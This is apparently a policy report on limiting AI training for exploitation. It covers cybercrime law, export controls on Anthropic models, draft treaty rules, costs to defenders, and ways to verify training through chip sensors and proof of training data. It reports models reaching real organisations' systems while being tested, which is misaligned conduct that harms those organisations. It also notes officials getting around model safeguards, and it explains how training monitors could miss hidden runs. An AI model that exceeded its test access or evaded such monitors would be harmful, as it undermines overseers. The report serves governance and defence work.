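GitHub consulted its users and published a new policy in June 2021. It explicitly allows exploits, malware and vulnerability research that have both defensive and offensive uses. It forbids using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example as the server from which malware fetches its instructions. GitHub may restrict access to dual-use content when abuse of that content is very widespread. Its preferred restriction is to put the content behind a login. Removal is a last resort, and the owner can appeal.

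The dispute over GitHub's removal of an exploit led to a policy that protects exploits more than the practice it replaced. A developer who collects the thousands of exploits on GitHub for training isn't supporting an attack, and even if GitHub required a login, the developer would only need to create an account.

A platform has some advantages over a treaty. GitHub rewrote its rule in about three months, could judge each file separately, and didn't need countries to agree. But its policy covers only what it hosts, and the Exchange exploit was soon available elsewhere.

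### Criminal law and the question of intent

Most exploits are legal under criminal law unless a person intends to use them to commit an offence. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001 and has more than 80 parties. Article 6 requires them to criminalise producing, selling, procuring, importing or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access to a computer. Possession can also be a crime.

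The article applies only if the person acts intentionally, without right, and with the intent that someone will use the program to commit one of those offences. It explicitly exempts making or possessing a program for another purpose, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Parties can opt out of most of the article, but must still criminalise selling or distributing passwords and access codes for these offences.

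The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime. According to the convention's explanatory report, they rejected this because prosecutors would have found it nearly impossible to prove that a program had no other purpose. Covering every program that criminals might use would have included ordinary administrative tools. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise, and where that word leaves a case unclear, the outcome depends on the intent requirement.

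Germany's experience shows how much a restriction's effect depends on the wording of national law. Its 2007 law, section 202c of the criminal code, covers programs whose purpose is to commit computer offences. As a precaution, the researcher Stefan Esser removed exploits for the programming language PHP from his website, and the developer of KisMAC, a tool for examining wireless networks, moved the project out of the country. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints against the law because it found that the complainants weren't at risk. The court read the law as covering only programs whose makers intended them for crime, not every program suitable for it.

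Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a lower threshold. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offence, even if the supplier doesn't want that. This could worry a company that sells a strong hacking model to anonymous customers, though the company could argue that misuse isn't "likely" because most of them are defenders.

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, repeats the Budapest formula almost word for word, including the intent requirement and the exception for authorised testing. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. More than 100 security researchers had asked negotiators for stronger protection, because independent researchers often test products without the maker's permission and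 so can't rely on the exception for authorised testing. The final text encourages states to recognise the contribution of legitimate security research, subject to domestic law, which is weaker than an exemption.

These conventions could cover some training. If a criminal group fine-tuned an open-weight model on stolen exploits and sold it to people who extort hospitals, the model would fit the phrase "adapted primarily" for committing offences quite well, and the group's intent would be easy to show. The same article wouldn't cover Xiaomi or Anthropic, even if their training tasks were identical, because their models have many lawful uses. Intent is a sensible way to separate criminals from researchers, but it doesn't cover a lawful developer whose model other people later misuse, which is the case a limit on training would be meant to address.

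### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hacking for hire and the market for vulnerabilities and exploits. It therefore addresses the exploit trade more directly than Wassenaar does, but its documents are political commitments with no legal force.

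In April 2025 participating states agreed on a Code of Practice, and more than 20 initially supported it. Under the code, governments should regulate companies by using export controls and holding irresponsible ones to account. As customers, they should vet suppliers, oversee their own use of the tools and have a process for deciding when to disclose a flaw. They should also avoid obstructing legitimate security research.

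The part about customers is the most useful precedent, because governments are major buyers of exploits and can influence sellers without having to define which files are forbidden. A similar commitment could ask states to buy models only from developers that keep their exploit collections secure. It would have less effect on training environments, because the known customers are AI laboratories, which don't get most of their income from governments. The supporters also don't include China and Russia, two of the strongest state attackers, or Israel, home to several leading spyware companies.

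### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls directly to an AI model because of its hacking ability. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the Commerce Department acted after officials found ways around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The order targeted foreign access, but Anthropic responded by shutting down both models almost immediately.

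The US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 around June 12 and lifted them on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In return, Anthropic promised to tell officials about malicious use of its models, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

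The government could move this fast because one known American company ran both models on servers it controlled. No single company has that control over exploit datasets. If Commerce had banned exports of the training data, copies of the public part would have remained all over the world. If Anthropic had released the models' parameters for download before the order, shutting down its own service wouldn't have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

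The reported commitments apply to models that already exist, and none of them limits what Anthropic trains on. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which is better at exploitation. The episode shows that a government can interrupt access to a hacking model and may prefer supervised access to a long ban. The government ended its ban too soon to show whether a long one would have held up.

### China's export catalogue and training data

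China's reported consultation dealt more directly with training material. In July 2026, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about limiting the transfer of key data used to train their models. The account relies on two unnamed people involved in the talks and does not mention exploits. The reported aim was to keep Chinese technology and start-ups out of Western hands.

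Industry participants reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. At the time, downloadable models were helping Chinese developers win users abroad. TechRepublic also reported that the measures, if adopted, could become part of the next revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports.

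The draft revision came on October 16. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement from the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until November 15. In the meantime, exporters must register before selling a listed technology to a foreign recipient or licensing it for use abroad, and when a foreign party takes control of its owner. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement also covers exports already under way on the day of the announcement.

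Two of the entries concern hacking. According to the ministry's answers to reporters in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI by requiring a licence. The ministry said it would prohibit the first because attackers could use it against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and because non-state groups might acquire it.

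The split treats discovery more leniently than attack, as do Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5, which let customers look for flaws in source code. The proposal is an important precedent because a major government would be controlling AI hacking technology by name. The ministry doesn't mention exploit datasets or training environments in its explanations. A company that exported a method for generating malicious code might include its training data in the technology, but whether the prohibition would cover that data if sold separately depends on the detailed entry.

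Another entry does mention training data. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists large models that provide services after training on China's "core data" among the proposed prohibitions. Core data is the most sensitive category under China's Data Security Law and covers data that bears on national security and the foundations of the economy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the entry covers the core technologies of such models.

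Under this entry, unlike the other measures discussed here, a model's legal status depends on its training data. But the entry restricts exporting the model, so a company could still train on core data and use the result inside China. It also protects data that the state considers its own, while exploit material comes mostly from public projects that belong to no state.

The exceptions are wide. MOFCOM excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which would presumably include the public exploits and training methods described earlier. Chinese companies could also keep selling access to restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which the ministry doesn't regard as exporting the technology, according to Xinhua. A foreign customer could therefore use a restricted model to look for flaws without receiving the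 model itself. Even new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences in the restricted category.

These exceptions make sense for a government that wants to keep its companies' know-how at home while they sell services abroad, but they would be serious gaps in an agreement meant to limit hacking skill. The American order did the opposite, cutting off access to the finished models. Rivals responded to those models anyway. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Export controls can keep a rival from receiving a model, but they also give it another reason to train one.

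### Rules on publication, transfer and intent

The precedents restrict three different acts, and each leaves a lawful developer a way to train.

| What the rule restricts | Precedents | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | China's 2021 limits on publishing, GitHub's policy | Use existing copies, or work out attacks from public patches |
| Transfer | Wassenaar, the American order on Anthropic's models, China's draft catalogue | Train at home on public or domestic material |
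| Criminal intent | Budapest Convention, UN convention | Train for defence, authorised testing or general use |

China's 2021 rules also restrict transfer by banning the sharing of undisclosed flaws with most foreign recipients. The Pall Mall code supports action on transfer and recommends that governments control their own purchases.

Combining the rules would close some gaps but not the most important one, which is that none of them restricts training as such. A laboratory could install an old version of Lanternfish, have its own model write an exploit, and train the next model on the successful attempts. If it published nothing, sent nothing abroad and wanted to sell a tool for finding bugs, it would comply with all of the rules.

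However it was worded, a new prohibition would have to cover training on home-made exploits inside the laboratory. Publication and transfer involve a recipient, and a criminal case can draw on messages, payments and victims, but the developer may be the only one with records of this training. China's core-data entry would already require officials to find out what a model had learned from, but they would be asking companies under their own jurisdiction.

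## What exactly could an agreement prohibit, and what would defenders lose?

An agreement could ban the publication of exploits, license the companies that sell practice environments, forbid training that rewards successful attacks, require developers to declare such training, or confine it to approved sites. Defenders would probably lose most from the publication ban and least from the duty to declare. The ban on rewards targets exploit development most directly, but it needs a legal distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which is much easier to draw for memory errors than for web flaws or bad configurations.

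### Five draft rules

All five rules are hypothetical, and each has just enough wording to show whom it would catch. A publication ban might read:

> No one shall publish or host code that uses a vulnerability to take control of a system or to gain access that the system's security settings should prevent.

A ban on publishing exploits would bind researchers, archives such as Exploit-DB and platforms such as GitHub. It would exempt private exchange with people who are fixing a flaw or handling an incident, as the Wassenaar Arrangement has since 2017. It would also exempt inputs that only crash a program, and exploits for software deliberately made vulnerable for teaching. Developers would lose new public exploits to train on. They would keep prose write-ups, and *Cyber-Zero* produced useful training traces from write-ups alone. Extending the ban to prose would outlaw much of what security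 teachers and journalists publish.

A seller licence would apply to companies such as Bugcrowd and Turing:

> No one shall sell offensive training environments to an AI developer without a licence from the state where the seller is based.

The licence could require sellers to check their customers and keep records of what they supplied. Free research releases and environments that developers build for their own use would be exempt. The rule would stop sellers from supplying targets and graders to unapproved buyers, which would hinder only those who couldn't build their own.

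A reward ban would apply to the training:

> No developer shall train a model for general release by rewarding it for taking control of a system or gaining access that the system's security settings should prevent, or by having it imitate attempts selected because they did so.

"General release" means offering the model to the public or publishing its parameters. The ban would exempt rewards for crashes and patches, as well as models reserved for vetted users. It would prevent developers from using the verifiable reward but would not restrict the exploits themselves.

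The wording avoids the phrase "unauthorised access" because a developer owns its practice targets and authorises every attack on them, so a ban in those words would prohibit nothing. It includes a clause on imitation because CTF-Dojo used its automatic check to choose which traces the model would copy, rather than as a reward, and a ban on rewards alone would not have covered that.

Even with the exemption for vetted users, rewarding Mythos 5 for exploitation during training would make it illegal to release Fable 5, because the two Anthropic models share the same parameters. Anthropic could comply by adding the exploitation training last, to a separate copy for vetted users, but it would then have to maintain two models.

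A duty to declare could be broader, because it forbids nothing:

> A developer that gives a model more than 100,000 training attempts at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities shall, before release, report to its government the number and type of tasks and the model's results on agreed tests.

The threshold is illustrative. Xiaomi's model made roughly 1,000 hacking attempts per training step, so Xiaomi would cross the threshold after about 100 steps. A class exercise would stay far below it. Governments could exchange summaries of the reports. Developers would lose some secrecy but could keep using all the same inputs.

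Finally, a facility rule would restrict where the training happens:

> Developers shall train models with rewards for exploitation only at sites that a party has approved, and shall not let attack traffic, exploits or traces leave those sites.

The rule would bind developers and the cloud companies that rent them computers, and deny the training to anyone without access to an approved site. Small projects would need an exemption. Safety is a reason for such a rule even without a treaty. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews preliminary reports of models that reached real organisations' systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skill. It suggests listing every tool, password and network path the model could use, testing those paths before the run, and naming someone who can stop it, all of which an inspector could check.

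Traces need protection as well. Brumley published ExploitBench's environments but withheld Mythos's transcripts, partly because they contained new working exploits.

### Four test cases

Four ordinary uses of exploit datasets and offensive training environments show where the rules would cause problems. In the first, a company trains a model to audit Lanternfish, and the grader rewards the model for each distinct crash it triggers.

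In the second, a tester checks the patch by running an exploit against the old version of the software, where it should succeed, and then against the new one, where it should fail. The first run is essential because an exploit that fails on both versions isn't evidence that the patch works. If no exploit exists, the tester or a model has to write one.

The third case is a university capture-the-flag (CTF) course, whose students attack practice targets, read write-ups and sometimes fine-tune small models. Many of the people who defend systems were taught this way. Brumley describes a teenager, Richard Zhu, who learned by looking up whatever a challenge required, reading write-ups and copying what worked. Two years after starting, Zhu won Pwn2Own, one of the most demanding hacking contests.

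In the fourth, a government safety institute measures how well a new model can attack a network.

| Rule | Crash grader | Patch tester | University course | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | Permitted | Loses public exploits, must get or write them privately | Keeps teaching targets, loses real exploits | Can run tests, can't publish working solutions |
| Seller licence | Needs a licensed seller if it buys | Unaffected unless it buys environments to train a model | Mostly unaffected | Needs a licensed seller if it buys |
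| Reward ban | Permitted | Can run exploits, can't train a public model to write them | Can teach, can't release a model trained on successful break-ins | Permitted if its models stay private |
| Duty to declare | Reports large training runs | Reports only if it trains at scale | Below the threshold | Gains information |
| Facility rule | Permitted | Can test anywhere, must train at an approved site | Needs the exemption for small projects | Needs approval if it trains models |

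The publication ban is a poor option because it would harm three of the four users, while AI developers could still use existing archives, public patches and exploits they write themselves. The seller licence would do little harm to anyone, but it would also have little effect on a large laboratory. The usual definition of an offensive training environment also covers environments that reward only crashes, so a government that wanted to spare bug-finding would have to limit the licence to environments that check for control or access.

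Many of the results depend on exemptions, and someone has to decide who gets them. Anthropic already runs a private system for doing this. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, who need them because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cyber work. According to the company's help pages, customers who want to validate an exploit or run an authorised penetration test may need to join, and the patch tester would be one of them. Organisations using Anthropic's developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, but independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply only for the tier called Defense Access.

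Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A treaty would move some of those decisions to governments. The decisions might then be easier to appeal, but a government could also favour its own companies and turn down researchers who embarrass them.

### The line between discovery and exploitation

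The reward ban and the facility rule both treat finding a flaw as acceptable and exploiting it as dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 partly follow this distinction, though they block penetration testing as well as exploit generation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5, so even a partial distinction makes a large difference to customers.

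However, a company can draw this line more easily than treaty negotiators can. Anthropic screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activity, then uses a second model to judge suspicious cases in context. It can exempt customers it has vetted and change the line whenever it likes. A treaty on training would need a definition that developers could apply to thousands of tasks before the model had any customers, and amending the treaty could take years.

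For memory errors, the definition could use the stages from a crash to full control of the program. In its OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic treats anything beyond making the program write where it shouldn't as a sign of more serious risk. If a treaty banned training rewards only for full control, a developer could reward everything up to writing a chosen value at a chosen address, and the model might manage the rest with its general skill. Banning rewards for anything beyond a crash is safer, and a grader can check for crashes with an ordinary sanitizer.

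Mozilla's experience suggests that many defenders could accept that line. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to judge how serious a Firefox bug is. It goes by the type of memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. Mozilla says it does this to avoid dismissing bugs that later turn out to be exploitable and to leave more time for finding and fixing others.

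Even at Mozilla, defensive testing becomes hard to distinguish from attack development when the model looks for sandbox escapes. The model is allowed to change Firefox's code inside the sandboxed process, as if an attacker had already taken over that process. It must then show that it can affect the privileged part of the browser. One test case Mozilla published reliably exploits a timing error between the two. Mozilla needed the test case to confirm the bug, but it is also a large part of a real attack.

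Many flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic (2026) has reported flaws to open-source projects, including one that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat and another that let an outsider read the database of the publishing program Ghost. The convincing way to prove such a flaw is to become the administrator or read the data. A grader that rewarded a model for finding these flaws would therefore reward access that the system should prevent, which the draft ban would prohibit. PrivEsc-LLM has the same problem because it looks for configuration mistakes and proves each one by gaining root access, with no earlier stage that corresponds to a crash.

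Ordinary programming work makes the line even harder to draw. Suppose a programmer repairs an online shop that let customers see each other's invoices, and writes a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. The request fails on the repaired version but succeeds on the old one, so the test is a working exploit for the old version. Someone could turn this repair into a coding task that rewards a model for writing a test whose result differs between the two versions, without ever thinking of the task as hacking.

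Debugging tasks can do the same for memory errors. A compiler bug may make a program treat a number as the address of an object. A good test for the bug might print memory that the program shouldn't be able to read, which ranks above a crash on the exploitation ladder.

A treaty could exempt tasks whose primary purpose is debugging, borrowing the "primarily" test from the Budapest Convention. But a developer of a general coding model could truthfully claim that purpose for almost any of its tasks. A more practical rule would count tasks. It might apply only when a developer draws more than a set number of them from vulnerability records, though developers could avoid it by using ordinary bug trackers instead.

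Training a model on permitted tasks may also improve its skill at prohibited ones. Xiaomi rewarded MiMo for reproducing crashes, which the ban would allow. The model also became much better at exploit development, though part of that gain came from general improvement. A developer could therefore obey the ban and still release a model that writes exploits.

The most workable agreement would cover only memory errors in heavily defended software such as browsers, phones and operating-system kernels. In that software, crashing a program is easiest to distinguish from taking control of it, and the measured gaps between finding a flaw and exploiting it are largest. The agreement would leave out the stolen passwords and bad configurations that ordinary criminals use, but models already handle those well without much special training.

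### What evaluators need

A safety institute needs to test the strongest version of a model before release, with few restrictions. The British institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and warned that a higher limit would probably have improved the results. The safeguards also have to be off, because an evaluator learns little about a model's skill from a refusal.

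Evaluators also need harder tests. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its Opus 5 evaluations because the best models already scored at or near the maximum. A publication ban would make it harder to share replacements, since anyone checking a result wants to see the exploit that produced it.

Some evaluators need to train models too. Cheap training more than doubled PrivEsc-LLM's success rate, so an institute that tested an open-weight model only by prompting it could badly underestimate how capable a criminal could make it. The reward ban permits this training if the institute never releases the trained model. The facility rule would require the institute to become an approved site, which seems reasonable for a government body already running simulated attacks.

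An exemption for government institutes alone would be too narrow, because private companies also do this defensive work. Anthropic hired three outside companies to attack Opus 5's safeguards, and one of them spent about 100 hours on it. Anthropic also has an automated attacker try to get past the safeguards on tasks such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server, and a program checks whether the attack worked. These tasks look just like an offensive training environment. The classifier that blocks harmful requests was trained on a dataset of harmful cyber exchanges, so a badly worded ban on exploit datasets could prevent a developer from building the safeguards that governments want.

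### What defenders have gained

Mozilla has published the clearest numbers. It fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Of the bugs fixed in April, Claude Mythos Preview found 271 in its work on Firefox 150, and people outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 internally and divides them roughly equally among bugs that Mythos Preview found but were fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

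Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. One bug was 15 years old and another 20, so the April figure includes a backlog that Mozilla can clear only once. A single serious bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must also get past the other layers of defence.

Companies in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work, also report gains. According to Anthropic's first update on the project, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

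In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Brumley points out that the contest checked only whether a system could crash the program. The reward ban would allow training on the same check.

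None of this shows how much cyber-specific training has helped defenders. If Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general training, as Anthropic says, Mozilla would have lost nothing under a ban on cyber training. Even if Anthropic is wrong, defenders may not need such training to find crashes, since Opus 5 later did well at that without it. The contest teams also relied heavily on ordinary commercial models. The figures show that defenders benefit greatly from capable models, but they are weak evidence that defenders need models trained on exploitation.

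### Fixing lags behind finding

Defenders benefit from a discovered flaw only after someone fixes it, and fixes have fallen far behind discoveries. By early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software and reported 5,087 of them to maintainers. It knew of patches for 629, about one in eight of those reported.

The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added 11,813 candidates in the meantime. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a count of 4,866 flaws reported but not marked as fixed.

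Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the totals differ because VulnCheck counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also includes patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark that way. The larger measure has grown faster. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, quoted Anthropic's figure as 421, so it rose by 208 in about two months. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its harsher language. Even by Anthropic's count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

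Checking the reports is the slow part. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real, but Anthropic has also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% that rating.

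Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws had become easier than ever. Defenders who already have more suspected flaws than they can check would lose little if models became slightly worse at finding new ones, because reliable proof and acceptable patches matter more to them. Mozilla abandoned its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 because of false alarms, and succeeded once its system could write and run a test case for each suspected bug. Cornelißen's small project checks every flaw and attaches a proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported.

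This favours exempting crash proofs and patch-writing from the prohibition. A broader ban on security tasks could make the backlog worse, because models with less training in proving that a bug is real might generate even more false reports for maintainers.

### Who would lose more?

Attackers would arguably lose more than defenders from a reward ban because they need a working exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw from a crash report alone, as Mozilla does. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is consistent with exploitation being harder than finding flaws, although maintainers may have fixed many of these flaws before attackers could use them. If exploitation is the harder step, a ban that worked would take away something attackers need and most software maintainers can do without.

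Many defenders need exploits. Patch testers and penetration testers use them every day, and a maintainer facing hundreds of reports could use one to decide which flaw to fix first. Incident responders have to examine real attack code. Siddik describes a case in which commercial safeguards blocked responders from analysing the commands and malicious files in an attack because the safeguards couldn't distinguish the responders from attackers. A legal restriction could make the same mistake and subject defenders to fines.

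Small organisations could also lose affordable tools. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* argues that many defenders can't send sensitive data about their systems to an outside company. PrivEsc-LLM runs on their own hardware and costs about 83 times less per successful test than Claude Opus 4.7. The reward ban would have prohibited the Vienna researchers from publishing it, because it was trained with rewards for gaining root access. A criminal could repeat the training for little more than the cost of renting the hardware and would have no reason to declare it.

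Whether attackers or defenders would lose more depends mostly on who complies. If every developer of strong models obeyed a narrow reward ban, attackers would probably lose more, because defenders could still find and patch vulnerabilities and vetted testers would keep their restricted models. If even one capable developer ignored the ban and released its model's parameters, attackers could use that model at once. Defenders could download it too, but many companies would hesitate to run a model trained in breach of a treaty.

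Developers can also restrict what users receive instead of restricting training. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, and that a service that returns only a patch or a security alert is much safer. A bank could then benefit from a model that can write exploits, but nobody at the bank could ask it for an exploit. This can't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has direct access to it. Limits on training would therefore add the most protection for open-weight models, and a reward ban that applied only to them would not affect hosted services for defenders.

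## Could one state see what another state's developers train on?

A state could see what another state's developers train on only with the other state's cooperation, and even then not reliably. A state can detect large numbers of AI chips in another country, and with sensors inside a data centre it could probably tell whether the chips are training a model. To learn whether the model was trained on hacking, the state would need the developer's records and some way to confirm that they are complete. Researchers have designed ways to check training records, but have tested them only on small models. Their main method doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, the stage that uses offensive training environments.

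*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. For exploit training, a state could look for that confidence in six places.

| Where to look | Access needed | What an inspector could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data | Roughly how much computing power a site has | What the chips are computing |
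| Workload patterns | Sensors or software inside the data centre | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work | What the model is learning |
| Training logs and data | The developer's data, code and saved copies of the model | The content of the training on record | Anything missing from the records |
| Purchases | The accounts of sellers or developers | Who bought practice environments, and of what kind | Environments that developers build themselves |
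| The finished model | Use of the model, ideally without safeguards | What the model can do | How it learned to do it |
| Insiders | Staff who will talk, or intelligence sources | Potentially anything | Work known only to a few loyal people |

### Chips, power and workloads

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and often several months. The chips come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore builds verification around chips. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms are too compact to track in the same way.

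But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. That difference can be small. Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks for Xiaomi's MiMo, so the same run without those tasks would have looked much the same from outside the building.

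Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper cites classifiers that combined power data with signals such as network traffic and memory use, and identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

A sensor attached to the chip's power supply works better. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples. Their classifier identified whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because updating the model's parameters produces a distinct electrical pattern.

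Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that compares GPU supply current with a recording made during permitted work and flags departures. In recordings from one day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method requires a reference recording that contains only permitted work, because the monitor can miss hidden training if the recording also includes training.

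Both studies used a single chip, and a frontier cluster has thousands. The inspecting state would also need to install its probes inside the other state's data centres and make sure nobody tampered with them. The probes would then be useful for verifying a pause in training, but much less useful for verifying an agreement that restricted only some training material, because a parameter update uses the same operations whether the model has just attempted a break-in or a mathematics problem.

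### Linking chips to training records

Shavit's scheme is meant to use the chips to show what developers train on. At random times, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The firmware then computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would be different if the copy changed at all. The hash is stored where the developer can't alter it.

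The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, they ask for the transcript of the run that produced it. They then repeat a few stretches of the training, starting each from one checkpoint and checking whether the result is close to the next. If the results are close enough, they can search the transcript for prohibited material.

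Shavit lists exploit code in a model's training text as something inspectors could look for. Another example, which is close to a rule on training environments, would bar a model from exceeding a set score on agreed tests if it had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

Finally, governments would keep a registry tracking every specialised chip from the factory to its owner. Without it, a developer could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

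Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip chosen at random has a 4% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past month. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year give:

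1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 90%

The number of inspections rises quickly for smaller runs. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only about 10 of the 100,000 chips for a year, and catching it would take about 24,300 inspections. Assuming there were 10 million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

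A frontier developer's cyber training would usually be part of a run that inspectors could find this way. They would miss the training of a small specialist model such as PrivEsc-LLM, which used so little hardware that renting it cost about $121.

The scheme has several demanding requirements. The chips need secure firmware, which many chips in use in 2023 lacked. Inspectors must physically examine the chips, because an owner with unlimited access can eventually defeat the built-in protections. The developer must also be unable to produce a convincing false transcript, and Shavit leaves that problem unsolved.

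### Checking what a model trained on

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) examine the problem of false transcripts. They call a solution "proof of training data", and give texts on creating exploits as an example of what an auditor would want to know about.

In their method, the developer hashes the whole dataset before training and uses the hash to generate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order. A developer can't easily substitute a harmless dataset afterwards, because the checkpoints wouldn't match the order generated from the new dataset's hash.

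The inspector next tests whether each checkpoint really learned from the data the developer says it did. Language models briefly remember text they have just trained on, so they predict it a little better than similar text they haven't seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is:

M(d, W) = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.2 on documents kept out of training and 3.0 on documents from the stretch of training it has just finished, its average score is the difference, 0.2. The score would be close to 0 if the developer had made up the checkpoint or trained on something else. Testing 1% of the documents in each stretch was enough to see the pattern.

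The last step is to repeat any stretch of training that looks suspicious, for instance because the parameters moved unusually far between two checkpoints. This is the most reliable test, but it takes the most compute. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the repeated stretches.

The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the tests detected the known ways of forging a transcript. Memorisation became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested had only about 1 billion parameters.

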